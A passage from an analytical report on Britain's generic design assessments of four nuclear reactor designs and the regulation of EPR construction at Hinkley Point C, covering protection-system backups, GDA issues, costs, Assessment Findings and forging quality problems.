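The overall figure is unchanged, but it no longer depends on a claim beyond the normal limit for a computer. The table also shows why the vendors could not easily reduce their claims without adding the backup, because the two computer platforms alone would now have a combined figure of one in a million, a thousand times worse than the original.

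Jones and colleagues explain that British regulators have long expected a design to cope with any sequence of faults likely to occur more than about once in 10 million years. The revised figures imply that if a fault requiring a shutdown happened once a year, both computer platforms would fail to respond about once in a million years. That is too often to ignore under the British rule, so the plant would have needed another way to shut down.

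The backup uses relatively simple electronics and performs only the most necessary functions. It has four separate divisions and acts automatically when at least two detect a problem. One faulty division therefore cannot shut down the reactor by mistake, and the system still works if two divisions fail to respond. The vendors designed it to need no operator action for the first 30 minutes. After that, operators can use manual controls wired directly to the equipment's switchgear, without going through a computer.

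EDF and AREVA also agreed to make communication from the protection system one-way and to justify any exceptions individually. They added Class 1 displays and controls and moved several other systems into a higher class. For example, they raised the main reactor controls from Class 3 to Class 2.

### What remained after the Issue closed

HSE closed the Regulatory Issue in November 2010, and World Nuclear News' *EPR system modifications satisfy UK regulator* reported that HSE was satisfied with the vendors' efforts. In closing the Issue, HSE accepted the vendors' approach before most of the evidence for it existed. According to ONR's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013), the regulator moved the vendors' remaining actions into a Regulatory Observation. It then transferred those still open at the end of Step 4 to a new list of problems that the vendors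 had to solve before construction.

Later work showed that HSE had been right to worry about shared weaknesses. When the vendors compared the two computer platforms in detail, they found that the platforms shared some hardware and software components. They agreed to replace firmware (built-in software) in Teleperm XS and a communications chip in the Siemens platform, and they ruled out using a second chip. An inspector who looked only at the overall diagram of the control systems could easily have missed these components.

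ONR also found gaps in the vendors' documents. In their first report on the independence of the three protection systems, the vendors described what a demonstration would need to contain and promised to supply it later. ONR sent the report back, and the vendors rewrote it. Another analysis showed that a few functions of the main protection system would miss their reliability targets, so the vendors agreed to modify the design or test the system more often.

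ONR wanted evidence both that the software's developers had worked to high standards and that independent checks had found the software reliable. EDF and AREVA had relied mostly on the first, according to ONR's *Summary of the GDA Issue close-out assessment* (2012). The companies doubted that the methods for independent checking were mature enough, so they and ONR agreed on pilot studies to test them.

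The studies led to a programme with three main parts. Engineers would analyse the software mathematically to look for faults that tests might miss. They would also translate the machine code back into the original programming language to check that compiling it had introduced no errors. Finally, they would run about 50,000 tests, including 46,500 statistical tests on a single division. Passing all the statistical tests would be just enough to support a claimed failure probability of 1 in 10,000 with 99% confidence.

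All this was still a plan when GDA ended. The backup was also at an early stage, and the vendors had no definitive reliability data for the modules it would use. ONR was somewhat reassured because AREVA already used the underlying technology elsewhere. It accepted an outline safety case and left the future licensee to prove that the final equipment was reliable.

### Interim acceptance and the 31 GDA issues

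On 14 December 2011, ONR gave the EPR an interim Design Acceptance Confirmation (interim DAC) with a list of "GDA issues", which it considered significant but solvable. ONR stated in the *Interim Design Acceptance Confirmation for the UK EPR Reactor* (2011) that it did not intend to allow safety-related construction of the reactor and its neighbouring buildings until the vendors had resolved every issue.

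Of the 31 GDA issues on the list, six concern the control systems and six civil engineering. Five are about how the plant would respond to faults, and four are about dangers inside the plant, such as floods and dropped loads. The other ten cover subjects from reactor chemistry to human error.

The vendors had to write a resolution plan for each GDA issue, and the regulators checked these plans before granting interim acceptance. This allowed ONR to announce a result while making clear that work remained. The plans also publicly committed the vendors to specific documents and dates, although they later revised some of the dates.

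ONR used a different category, the Assessment Finding, for matters that did not need to delay the start of construction. The same equipment could have both a GDA issue and an Assessment Finding. The non-computerised backup had a GDA issue because the vendors had not shown that their design was adequate. Once they did, ONR closed the issue and wrote an Assessment Finding that required the licensee to justify the finished system before delivery to the site. The distinction is practical, but it depends on ONR's judgement of which evidence can safely be provided later.

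### The effect of Fukushima

One of the 31 GDA issues was about the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power supply, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its emergency generators. The generators were supposed to back each other up, but most were within reach of the same wave. Three reactors lost cooling and melted down.

The Fukushima accident happened during the final year of Step 4. ONR's chief inspector, Mike Weightman, wrote an interim and a final report on its lessons for Britain, and ONR required EDF and AREVA to show how they would apply those lessons to the EPR. The companies needed the final report to complete their plans. By the end of September 2011, the regulators had agreed every resolution plan except those on Fukushima, according to World Nuclear News' *Update issued on UK GDA progress* (2011).

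Fukushima also gave more weight to some of ONR's existing concerns. For example, a separate GDA issue covered the pool where used fuel is kept under water to stop it overheating. The vendors agreed to remove some of the openings through which water could escape and to raise the safety class of the pool's cooling system. ONR considered that these changes also took account of Weightman's recommendation to minimise such openings in new reactors.

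### Final acceptance in December 2012

ONR closed the first GDA issue in March 2012. It used an extra panel of reviewers for this stage, and closed each issue only after the panel agreed that the vendors' response was adequate. The last issue required a consistent final set of safety documents, and the regulators closed it on 7 December, as ONR announced in *Last issue with UK EPR reactor confirmed as closed* (2012).

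During the extra year of work, ONR received about 450 more documents, asked 165 formal questions and spent around £7.5 million. This brought the cost of its whole EPR assessment to about £32 million. By the end, the design included 82 changes made during GDA.

On 13 December 2012, ONR issued its first DAC, for the EPR. It was satisfied that the risks were as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) "for this stage in the design process". The qualification matters for the control systems, because the licensee still had to finish designing and testing them.

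### Was the backup worth its cost?

John Fingleton, who led a government taskforce on nuclear regulation, used the backup as an example of the cost of meeting distinctive British requirements. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) reports that the backup needed 76 extra equipment cabinets in each of the two reactor units at Hinkley Point C, which EDF is building in Somerset. The control panels in the main control room had to double in size. Designing the backup took more than a decade, and the extra equipment and larger buildings added hundreds of millions of pounds to the project's cost.

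Only part of that money went on the backup. Fingleton's figure also includes two extra floors in the safeguard buildings, which house safety equipment around the reactor. These floors hold additional air conditioning, needed partly for the backup and partly because British rules put the cooling for the control equipment in a higher safety class. Fingleton does not divide the cost between these two causes. ONR's 2012 summary describes what are probably the same floors as one extra storey on each of two buildings. It attributes them to a GDA issue about the loss of ventilation, cooling and other support systems, and does not mention the backup.

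The air conditioning was still part of the argument about independence, because three separate protection systems offer much less protection if they all overheat when one cooling system fails. ONR had found that EDF and AREVA lacked a proper safety case for losing these support systems. The upgraded cooling addressed this weakness, which a third set of electronics could not fix by itself.

Comparing the British result with those of other countries gives no clear answer. The Finnish EPR had a hardware backup before HSE raised its Issue, so it is hard to dismiss the idea as peculiar to Britain. France had joined Britain and Finland in rejecting the original connections, but according to Fingleton, the two computer systems at Flamanville 3 were different enough to satisfy French rules. The French decision shows that a competent regulator could accept an EPR without a third system, but not that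 the third system adds no safety. The reactors would have to run for an impossibly long time before their accident records could show whether it does.

Whether the law requires a backup can depend on the unknown rate at which both computer platforms fail together. Suppose that the plant needs its protection system once a year, that both platforms fail together once in a million demands, and that every such failure causes £100 billion of damage. The expected loss is £100,000 a year, or £6 million over 60 years before discounting. If the law required the operator to spend up to ten times the benefit, the operator could refuse a backup that cost more than £60 million per reactor. But if the platforms fail together once in 100,000 demands, the threshold rises to £600 million, and the operator would have to install a backup costing £150 million per reactor, which would have been grossly disproportionate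 at the lower failure rate.

No one could have known in 2009 which of these cases was closer to the truth, so HSE relied on relevant good practice. Its argument was strong by that test, because other plants already had hardware backups. However, HSE did not estimate in its letter to the vendors what a backup would cost in a building designed without one. A measure that is reasonable in a plant designed for it from the start can be much less reasonable in one where it requires enlarging the buildings.

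GDA was supposed to prevent this kind of expense by finding problems while the design was still on paper, and it found this one before construction of the Hinkley Point C reactors started. But the vendors had begun with a detailed French design that was already under construction, so even a change on paper meant redesigning the rooms, the cooling and the control panels. The three regulators had identified the same fault by 2009, and the British project might have cost less if they had agreed on one remedy.

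## Three more designs, 2007–2022: what the AP1000, ABWR and HPR1000 reviews found

By early 2022, the American AP1000, the Japanese ABWR and the Chinese HPR1000 had also completed a full GDA. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) accepted all three. Their vendors had first developed them for other countries, so much of the work was building a safety argument that British regulators could assess. In several cases, trying to write that argument showed that the reactor itself needed changing.

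### The AP1000: 51 issues and a long pause

Westinghouse's AP1000 entered GDA in 2007, alongside the EPR. It relies heavily on passive safety systems, which use effects such as gravity and natural circulation where an older plant would use pumps.

ONR gave the AP1000 an interim Design Acceptance Confirmation (DAC) on 14 December 2011, the same day as the EPR's. The AP1000 had 51 unresolved GDA issues, compared with the EPR's 31. ONR raised 49 of the AP1000 issues alone and two jointly with the environmental regulator, according to the Environment Agency's *Generic design assessment of Westinghouse Electric Company LLC’s AP1000 nuclear power station*.

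EDF and AREVA resolved the issues on their list within a year, but Westinghouse stopped work in December 2011 and did not resume until August 2014. ONR's *Summary of the GDA issue close-out assessment of the Westinghouse Electric Company* (2017) gives no reason for the pause. Westinghouse probably stopped because it had no British customer. When it resumed, a company called NuGen was planning three AP1000s at Moorside in Cumbria, and World Nuclear News' *UK assessment of AP1000 design advances* reported that Westinghouse had timed the rest of the review to suit that project.

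One of the 51 issues concerned the main safety report. Westinghouse submitted the first version in December 2008, and ONR found that it was not a coherent case. It relied too heavily on a European document that Westinghouse had based on its American licensing submission. A revision in April 2009 made editorial corrections but no technical changes. ONR then reminded Westinghouse that neither the American nor the European document addressed British requirements, and asked for the claims, arguments and evidence to show that risks would be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

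The December 2009 version had the same weakness. Inspectors based their Step 4 assessment on it anyway, and used Queries and Observations to get the missing information. Westinghouse delivered a consolidated report on 30 March 2011, too late for ONR to assess it before the interim decision.

After the pause, Westinghouse revised the report chapter by chapter, and some technical chapters went through four or five drafts. ONR considered the final version much better and acceptable for closing GDA, but said Westinghouse had addressed its comments on the 2010 version only "to a certain extent". ONR also expected the future licensee to do much more work before the case could support construction.

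#### Condensate return

Another of the 51 issues concerned the water that cools the reactor after it shuts down, when radioactive decay continues to heat the fuel. If the normal cooling fails but the reactor's pipes are intact, hot water from the AP1000's core circulates naturally through a heat exchanger submerged in a large tank inside the containment building. The water in the tank eventually boils. The steam condenses on the cool steel wall of the containment, and most of the water runs back into the tank.

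The system can work for a long time without pumps if nearly all the water returns to the tank. Some is always lost, for example by dripping off the wall or collecting elsewhere in the building. If the tank's level drops too far, the exposed heat exchanger removes less heat.

Small differences in the loss matter a great deal. Suppose that the tank boils off 30 tonnes of water an hour, or 720 tonnes a day, and can lose 720 tonnes in total before cooling suffers. If 5% of the condensate fails to return, the tank loses 36 tonnes a day and lasts 20 days. If 20% fails to return, it lasts only five. (A real tank would last somewhat longer, because decay heat falls with time.)

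During Step 4, ONR found that Westinghouse had not provided enough evidence for the losses it assumed. The concern applied to every AP1000, including those under construction in China and the United States, where regulators had already finished their own equivalents of GDA. In response, Westinghouse carried out physical tests, altered the plant's hardware and revised its methods of analysis. It also changed its claims about how well the passive systems could bring the reactor to a stable, safe state and keep it there.

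#### Help from other regulators

ONR and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) both evaluated Westinghouse's work on condensate, and ONR thought the evaluations had strongly influenced the eventual solution. The two regulators also cooperated on the AP1000's squib valves, which a small explosive charge opens permanently. These valves must open when needed and at no other time. Westinghouse ran a common test programme for its Chinese and American plants, and the NRC gave ONR its final report on the testing.

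ONR also alerted the other regulators when it found signs that the calculations for some of the AP1000's major vessels might not comply with the American design code. Regulators in two other countries had already examined the design, and any error could have affected the plants under construction. ONR then arranged inspections with American regulators at Westinghouse's headquarters to check that the same mistakes would not happen again.

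#### Acceptance in 2017

The closing phase was slow. In January 2016, ONR reported that work on several topics had fallen behind schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulator reports 'slippage' in assessment of AP1000 design* (2016). ONR closed the first GDA issue in October 2016, more than two years after Westinghouse's return, and the last on 21 March 2017. Three days later, it decided to issue the DAC, about two months after the target date.

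This phase alone took about 500 questions, 1,020 meetings and nearly 6,000 days of ONR's time. Westinghouse paid around £11.5 million for that time and £2.5 million for contractors. No AP1000 was built at Moorside, because Toshiba decided in 2018 to wind up NuGen, which it owned.

### The UK ABWR: two serious shortfalls in the safety case

The Advanced Boiling Water Reactor (ABWR) had a longer record than the AP1000. Two were operating commercially in Japan by 1997, when the US regulator certified the design. Hitachi-GE, a joint venture of Hitachi and General Electric, based the British version on those two plants and entered GDA in 2013.

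The regulators raised two Regulatory Issues on the UK ABWR, both in 2015 and both about information that Hitachi-GE had failed to provide or justify.

#### How much radioactivity, and where

ONR and the environmental regulators raised one Issue about the "source term" during normal operation. A source term is an estimate of the types, amounts and locations of radioactive substances in a plant. Engineers use it to decide how thick the shielding should be and to estimate how much radiation workers will receive and what waste the plant will produce. An error in the source term may make all of these calculations wrong.

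The estimate affects a large part of a boiling water reactor, because water boils in the core and the steam goes straight to the turbine, carrying some radioactive material with it. Water chemistry also matters because it affects how quickly metal parts corrode, and the corroded particles become radioactive when they pass through the core.

Hitachi-GE proposed a water chemistry that many American boiling water reactors used but no ABWR had tried, according to ONR's *Summary of the GDA Assessment of Hitachi-GE Nuclear Energy, Ltd.’s UK ABWR* (2017). Measurements from the Japanese plants would therefore have been an incomplete guide to the source term. The regulators required Hitachi-GE to define and justify the source term, and they closed the Issue in 2016 after assessing its response.

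#### An incomplete estimate of risk

ONR raised the other Issue, about Hitachi-GE's probabilistic safety analysis (PSA), in July 2015. A PSA estimates how often each combination of failures would lead to an accident. For example, if a certain pipe breaks once in 10,000 years and the emergency cooling then fails once in 1,000 attempts, that sequence damages the core once in 10 million years. Analysts add up the frequencies of many such sequences to estimate the total risk and see which parts of the plant contribute most.

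A PSA that leaves out a whole class of accidents is misleading. Omitting fires, for instance, has the same effect on the total risk estimate as assuming that fires can never damage the reactor. The model ONR reviewed in Step 3 covered only faults in the plant's own systems while the reactor was producing power. ONR doubted that Hitachi-GE would deliver a PSA good enough for a meaningful assessment in the time available.

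Hitachi-GE expanded its PSA team's capability, improved its procedures and submitted a new analysis, according to ONR's specialist report on the subject. The new analysis also covered the used fuel pool, other facilities on the site, and hazards such as fire. ONR closed the Issue on 7 April 2017, according to Nuclear Engineering International. World Nuclear News' *UK ABWR clears last Regulatory Issue* quotes an ONR statement that the Issue had "represented a serious regulatory shortfall".

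ONR could compare the finished PSA with its numerical targets, one of which covers accidents that could eventually kill 100 or more people. The estimated risk of such accidents was about a tenth of the target's upper level, but still above its lower level. Hitachi-GE used the analysis to look for further reasonably practicable measures and added some to the design.

ONR issued the DAC in December 2017, having charged Hitachi-GE about £34 million. Hitachi's subsidiary Horizon Nuclear Power had already applied for a licence to build two ABWRs at Wylfa on Anglesey, but Hitachi withdrew from the project in 2020.

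### The UK HPR1000: comparing a Chinese design with British practice

The HPR1000 is a pressurised water reactor designed by China General Nuclear Power Corporation (CGN). CGN, its subsidiary General Nuclear International (GNI) and EDF submitted the British version for a proposed station at Bradwell in Essex. They based it on Unit 3 of the Fangchenggang power station, which was then under construction in southern China.

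British requirements differed from Chinese ones in policy as well as engineering. China manages used fuel differently, so the Fangchenggang design had no building for storing it on site, which a British plant would need until Britain has a permanent underground repository. CGN and EDF added a concept for this building and changed how the plant would handle some of its solid radioactive waste.

#### Searching for gaps

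The HPR1000 review had a more systematic ALARP demonstration than the first assessments. ONR's *Summary of the Step 4 Assessment of the UK HPR1000 Reactor* (2022) sets out what it expected the companies to do:

- explain how the design had evolved from earlier reactors and why it was safer
- compare every aspect of it with relevant good practice
- use risk assessment to look for possible improvements
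- show that no further improvement was reasonably practicable.

In practice, this is a gap analysis. Engineers identify where the design falls short of a recognised standard and consider ways to close the gap. They then either change the design or explain why no change is reasonably practicable.

CGN and EDF described their method in Step 2, and in Step 3 ONR examined how well they were applying it. In Step 4, the companies updated an ALARP report for each technical discipline and wrote another for the whole plant. A whole-plant report is useful because a change that reduces one risk can increase another. Thicker shielding, for example, may protect workers from radiation but make a pump harder to reach for maintenance.

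#### Turning 300 valves

The HPR1000's safety case, like the EPR's, relied on certain components, such as the reactor vessel, never breaking. CGN and EDF therefore reviewed the accidents inside the plant that might damage these components.

If a valve bursts, the pressure inside can throw out its stem or cover. The way the valve is mounted largely determines the direction they fly, so mounting it at a different angle can direct them away from a component that must not fail. A high-pressure pipe can also break, and the escaping water or steam can make it swing violently and hit nearby equipment.

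As a result of the review, the companies reoriented about 300 valves. They also modified other components and added restraints to stop broken pipes from swinging. Where the layout made a hazard unavoidable, they supplied analysis to show that the component would survive.

The review led to 95 design modifications. They included replacing fibrous insulation inside the containment with metal insulation, because if a pipe bursts, loose fibres can clog the filters through which the emergency pumps draw water.

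ONR raised no Regulatory Issues on the HPR1000, but the review did reveal a serious problem. CGN and EDF identified "significant shortfalls" in how the main protection system's computer platform was developed, compared with what Britain expects for the highest safety class. ONR accepted their plan to make up for these shortfalls and left the future licensee to carry it out. The design also had a second, hardware-based protection system, which made failure of the main one less dangerous. The regulators completed the assessment on 7 February 2022, and nobody has started to build an HPR1000 in Britain.

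### The four reviews compared

The table gives figures for all four designs. The charges are ONR's and do not include the Environment Agency's.

| Design and vendor | Start and final acceptance | ONR's charges | Queries | Observations | Issues | Assessment Findings | Built in Britain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP1000, Westinghouse | 2007 to March 2017 | About £14m for 2014–2017; total not found | 2,003 questions; breakdown by grade not found | Not found | Not found | 708 | No |
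| UK ABWR, Hitachi-GE | 2013 to December 2017 | About £34m | 1,519 | 82 | 2 | 201 | No |
| UK HPR1000, CGN, EDF and GNI | January 2017 to February 2022 | £9.3m for contractors; total not found | 1,774 | 60 | 0 | 243 | No |
| UK EPR, EDF and AREVA | July 2007 to December 2012 | About £32m | More than 1,600 questions | Not found | 2 | Not found | Two under construction |

These numbers are a poor way to rank the reactors. Inspectors may use one Query to request a missing page and another to request a major calculation, and they have some freedom in choosing a grade.

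Assessment Findings fell from 708 for the AP1000 to 201 for the ABWR, but this fall is also hard to interpret. It may partly reflect better safety cases, but ONR had also changed its approach to findings after the EPR review, and by 2017 it was recording less important matters separately as "minor shortfalls". Of the AP1000's findings, 596 dated from before the pause.

#### Faults in the design and faults in the argument

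Regulators need to find both dangerous flaws in a reactor's design and faults in how the vendor's safety case explains it. Either can occur without the other, and regulators often cannot tell at first which they have found.

Jones and colleagues noticed that vendors had often provided protection against hazards such as fires and floods, but had not shown rigorously enough that it would work. Better analysis might show that the protection is adequate, in which case only the documents need to change, or it might reveal a weakness in the plant, as it did with the AP1000's condensate.

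The same thing happened when ONR asked vendors to show that each major safety function had a second, different means of performing it. Most of the work this required was new accident analysis, some of which showed that a backup needed to meet a higher standard or needed extra signals to start it.

Other changes came from looking for ways to improve a design that already worked. Hitachi-GE proposed a system to control the acidity of a large pool of water inside the ABWR's containment after certain accidents. Radioactive iodine escapes into the air more easily from acidic water, so the system would reduce the harm from such an accident.

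The closing reports describe many more improvements to safety cases than to reactors, which suggests that faults in the argument were more common than faults in the design. But the reports do not sort the hundreds of questions into these two categories, so nobody can calculate the proportion from them.

#### Learning to write for a British regulator

Westinghouse took more than eight years, including the pause of nearly three years, to produce an acceptable main safety report. Hitachi-GE also had trouble with its safety case, but dealt with it much sooner. In November 2014, ONR raised an Observation about the company's process for writing safety cases and its ability to write them, and closed it in June 2015. Hitachi-GE hired specialists and wrote a manual on how to produce a British-style safety case.

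CGN's partner, EDF, had already been through GDA. It reviewed technical documents and contributed its experience from the EPR. Even so, early in Step 4 ONR did a "health check" of the whole safety case, and the companies had to draw up an improvement plan. They brought in British contractors to make it easier to trace each claim through the arguments to the evidence.

The regulator also learned from earlier reviews, in which it had struggled with subjects that cross several specialisms, such as the ventilation and cooling that had caused problems for the EPR. For the HPR1000, ONR identified 22 of these subjects and gave each one a team from the relevant disciplines, with one person responsible for reaching a common position.

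With experience, a vendor may learn to look for hazards it used to miss, or it may merely learn which phrases and document structures inspectors like. Only the first makes a reactor safer, and the 300 valves are evidence of it, because the companies changed the plant. A clearer document structure is harder to judge, although it at least makes errors easier for an inspector to find.

#### Did later reviews run faster?

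Later reviews were only slightly faster than the EPR's, which took about five years and five months from start to final acceptance. The ABWR took less than five years, which Hitachi's *UK ABWR successfully completes GDA process* (2017) describes as within its target, and the HPR1000 took five years and one month. The AP1000 took nearly ten years, or about seven without the pause.

All three reviews took much longer than the three and a half years the Health and Safety Executive had expected in 2008. In March 2017, the regulators expected to finish the HPR1000 review in 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Hitachi-GE and Westinghouse set for GDA completion* (2017), and they missed that date by a few weeks. The Covid-19 pandemic began soon after Step 4 of the review started, so inspectors held all 656 of that step's technical meetings online.

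The ABWR and HPR1000 improved on the first two designs by going straight to full acceptance, without an interim DAC and a list of GDA issues. The ABWR review took just over 20,000 days of inspectors' time, while ONR counted 29,000 days of regulatory effort on the AP1000. But four reviews are too few to show whether the process became more efficient. The AP1000 had unusual passive systems and its review was interrupted for a long time, while the ABWR had been operating in Japan for more than 15 years when its review began.

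### Why ONR refused none of them

All four reviews ended in acceptance, which might mean that the regulator is very good at getting problems fixed, or that it is unwilling to reject a design.

The published record supports the first explanation best. In GDA, an unsatisfactory answer normally leads to more work, and the vendor can keep trying for as long as it is willing to pay. ONR told Hitachi-GE that its PSA could prevent acceptance, and closed the Issue only after Hitachi-GE had replaced the analysis. Westinghouse waited more than five years between interim and full acceptance. In such a process, a refusal may look like a long delay, and a vendor that cannot solve its problems may withdraw before the regulators formally reject its design.

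Vendors may also have withdrawn weak designs or never submitted them, but the departures of the ACR-1000 and the ESBWR in 2008 are poor evidence of this because they are unexplained.

There is better evidence that the candidates were strong to begin with. All four designs had already gone through at least part of another country's regulatory process, and the ABWR had years of operating experience. The regulators also considered whether the HPR1000 project was viable before agreeing to spend time on it. A high acceptance rate is therefore unsurprising.

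A sceptic could still point to the pressure on ONR to accept designs. The government wanted new nuclear power stations, and vendors had spent tens of millions of pounds by the time ONR made its decisions. Inspectors had spent years working with the vendors on solutions. In the AP1000's closing report, the chief nuclear inspector, Richard Savage, praised ONR and Westinghouse for "working collaboratively in an enabling manner to achieve a shared outcome". ONR can also accept a design and leave unfinished matters to the licensee as Assessment Findings.

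ONR had some protection against this pressure. On the AP1000, an inspector had to defend closing a GDA issue before a panel, and senior staff outside the project reviewed the final acceptance. But they all worked for ONR, so these checks were better at catching one inspector's mistake than a reluctance shared by the whole organisation. The missed deadlines are stronger evidence that ONR resisted the pressure, because a regulator determined to accept the AP1000 could have done so in January 2017, as planned.

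We can learn very little from the acceptance rate. If ONR would refuse one in four designs of this quality, it would still accept four in a row about 32% of the time. The published reports also don't show how serious a problem would have to be for ONR to refuse a design, because every vendor that reached the end of a full review had solved its serious problems. The Assessment Findings, which are the problems ONR left to licensees, are a better test. If ONR had been avoiding refusals, some of them should have turned out to be too serious to postpone. Only the EPR can provide that evidence so far, because it is the only one of the four designs under construction in Britain.

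## After acceptance: Hinkley Point C, 2012–2026

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) granted a site licence for two EPRs at Hinkley Point C in November 2012, according to ONR's *Hinkley Point C* (2025). It accepted the EPR's design the following month. It could license the site first because a site licence does not cover the design. The licensee is NNB Generation Company (NNB GenCo), which EDF set up for the project.

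Construction at Hinkley has since tested whether ONR left the licensee any problem too serious to postpone, and whether the review missed faults in the accepted design.

### What the acceptance settled

A Design Acceptance Confirmation (DAC) is not legally binding and does not permit construction, and ONR warns vendors that a DAC does not guarantee a site licence. It is useful in practice because ONR promises not to reassess the accepted design unless someone changes it. ONR would also have to consider whether a DAC was still valid if new information, such as a revised engineering standard, undermined the original assessment.

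The EPR's DAC rested on a safety report that covered only the "nuclear island" of one generic unit, as ONR noted when it assessed NNB GenCo's own report for Hinkley. The nuclear island is the reactor building and the buildings around it that contain the main safety systems. Hinkley has two units and also needs the site-specific structures that GDA left out.

NNB GenCo therefore had to write a site-specific safety report. Exley explains that ONR assesses one such report before the licensee pours the first nuclear concrete, another before commissioning and a third before operation. The DAC meant that some of the work for the first report was already done.

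### What ONR left to the licensee

ONR records an Assessment Finding when it considers the generic safety case sufficient but will need more evidence later. At least one of these reasons must apply:

- The evidence depends on the site.
- It depends on a choice that the licensee has yet to make about the design, the operation of the plant or its own organisation.
- It requires a more detailed design than ONR can reasonably expect during GDA.
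- Someone must build or commission part of the plant first.

All four are reasons for waiting, and none limits how important the matter can be. ONR relies on its judgement that the generic case is already sufficient to guard against postponing something too serious.

Each finding has a deadline. ONR's *FOI202208023*, a list of EPR findings released in response to a freedom of information request, gives many examples. Before the containment building's pressure test, the licensee must analyse the containment using the properties of the concrete actually poured. Before loading fuel, it must show how it would control the nuclear reaction in the long term if the plant lost all AC power. Before raising the reactor's power, it must run the 50,000 tests of the protection system's software.

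One finding concerned the toughness of the reactor vessel's steel, meaning its resistance to crack growth. EDF and AREVA had proposed testing samples from each main forging (a large piece of steel pressed into shape) at 330°C. The inspector approved of this in ONR's *Step 4 Structural Integrity Assessment of the EDF and AREVA UK EPR* (2011), but also wanted tests at about 50°C on the forgings that neutrons would damage during operation. The licensee had to do this before installing the vessel, because changes would be extremely difficult afterwards. NNB GenCo also made a commitment to ONR about low test temperatures, and in 2024 ONR's specialists agreed that the company had met it.

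Other findings concerned the openings through which water could escape from the used fuel pool. The modifications EDF and AREVA proposed were enough to close the GDA issue, and ONR left the remaining work to the licensee, NNB GenCo. According to *ONR's Regulatory influence on the EPR Design in the UK* (ONR, 2024), NNB GenCo submitted the resulting design change in 2018. The change added a second barrier against leaks and altered both the tube through which fuel enters the building and the concrete around it.

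ONR's *EPR Being Built at Hinkley Point C* (2024) reports that 255 of the EPR's Assessment Findings were still open in October 2024. The member of the public who had asked about them gave the original number as 724, which ONR neither confirmed nor corrected. If that figure is right, about 35% were still open nearly 12 years after acceptance. Many could not have closed sooner, because their deadlines fall during commissioning.

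#### Did ONR postpone too much?

Two problems from GDA led to major engineering work afterwards. The first was ventilation, for which EDF and AREVA had lacked a proper safety case. In 2015, NNB GenCo set up a task force to find what ONR calls a "conceptual solution". The company then redesigned parts of the safeguard buildings, rearranged the equipment inside them and bought new types of cooling equipment.

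The second was the insulation around the main reactor components. As in the HPR1000, loose fibres could have clogged the emergency pumps' filters, and ONR had asked for proof that they would not. NNB GenCo eventually replaced nearly all the fibrous material with metal insulation, which takes up more space. It submitted the formal change in 2020 and described the work as a recovery project lasting several years.

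ONR concluded in 2024 that the modifications it had reviewed were "identified early and have remained largely unchanged since 2012". That is true of the protection systems, but it does not seem true of the ventilation, because a task force was still looking for a ventilation concept in 2015.

Neither problem endangered anyone, because NNB GenCo dealt with both before any fuel was on the site. But they show that ONR could accept a design while some of its buildings still needed substantial changes. ONR's acceptance was a better guide to whether the EPR could be made safe than to how much that would cost.

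### Hold points

NNB GenCo sets hold points wherever poor construction or commissioning could significantly affect nuclear safety. It checks its own readiness at each one, and ONR selects some that also need its permission. The steps ONR has permitted include lifting the first reactor building's dome, starting low-voltage commissioning and shipping the first steam generator, according to *The United Kingdom's Tenth National Report on Compliance with the Convention* (2026), which ONR prepared for DESNZ, the government's energy department.

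The installation of the first reactor vessel shows how this works. The vessel, which is about 13 metres long and weighs almost 500 tonnes, arrived at Hinkley in February 2023, as World Nuclear News' *In pictures* reported. The main risks of moving it into place were to workers and nearby equipment, and ONR would probably not have required formal consent for those alone. It required consent because some of the evidence about the vessel's strength had been missing when it left its French factory. ONR also wanted to publish its reasons for confidence in such an important component.

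NNB GenCo first listed 26 things it had to demonstrate. An internal panel examined the evidence at two meetings in the summer of 2024, and the company's internal regulator, a team that checks the project's work, added three more actions. The company's nuclear safety committee supported the installation in September. Meanwhile, ONR's specialists assessed the evidence about the steel and its site inspector checked the preparations for the lift. Twelve actions remained when NNB GenCo applied for consent, and it had to complete them before moving the vessel. It installed the vessel in December 2024.

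ONR allowed some of the evidence to come later. NNB GenCo, the licensee, had been due to resolve 64 Assessment Findings before installation. ONR was satisfied that 49 were closed and gave the company more time for the other 15 because the work they required would happen later. NNB GenCo had also listed 20 unresolved points when the vessel left the factory, and six were still open. It must resolve those six before hot functional testing, when operators heat and pressurise the plant without running the reactor.

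Postponing a deadline is sensible if the licensee cannot do the work earlier, but it weakens the hold point. A licensee can keep a vessel in storage until a test result arrives, but if it installs the vessel first and the result is bad, the vessel is much harder to remove.

### Excess carbon in Flamanville's reactor vessel

In late 2014, AREVA told the French regulator, ASN, about disappointing results from tests on steel from its Creusot forge. It had tested a spare part equivalent to the domed top and bottom of the reactor vessel at Flamanville 3, the French EPR. Both domes were already part of the vessel, which was in place in the reactor building, according to a consultant's report for Greenpeace France, *Irregularities and Anomalies Relating to the Forged Components of Le Creusot Forge* (2016). The Independent reported that the steel contained too much carbon. Excess carbon can make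 steel less tough, so cracks can spread more easily.

As a large ingot cools, carbon collects in some regions, a process called segregation. The forge has to cut off enough of the ingot to remove the worst of these regions.

ONR's inspector and a specialist adviser, Professor Knott, had considered this process during GDA. They asked how much of each ingot the forge would cut off and were satisfied with the answer. They accepted a limit of 0.22% carbon for the vessel's forgings and judged the forging methods to be "good, modern practice". They also accepted that samples from the bottom end of a hollow forging would represent the whole piece.

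The position of a sample matters a great deal. Suppose that a forging contains 0.18% carbon at the edge, where the forge takes its sample, and 0.26% in the middle. The sample passes the 0.22% limit, but the forging does not meet it. (The faulty parts at Flamanville were domes, so they do not disprove what ONR accepted about hollow forgings.)

A paper review could not have found the excess carbon, because the documents set a suitable limit on carbon and the fault was in the steel. It could have revealed that the evidence for the domes was inadequate if the inspectors had asked the vendors to cut up a spare dome and measure the carbon throughout it. AREVA found the fault through physical tests on a duplicate part, but only after the real parts had been built into a reactor.

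The corresponding controls at Hinkley are toughness tests on each main forging and a hold point before installation. ONR considers that these tests address the same concern as the French requirement for uniform steel in the domes.

#### Records that could not be trusted

Forges also have to report their results honestly. In 2016, investigators identified falsified records at the Creusot forge, which was due to supply Hinkley. Nuclear Engineering International reported that ONR responded with an inspection and rated its findings "amber", meaning that some arrangements were below standard.

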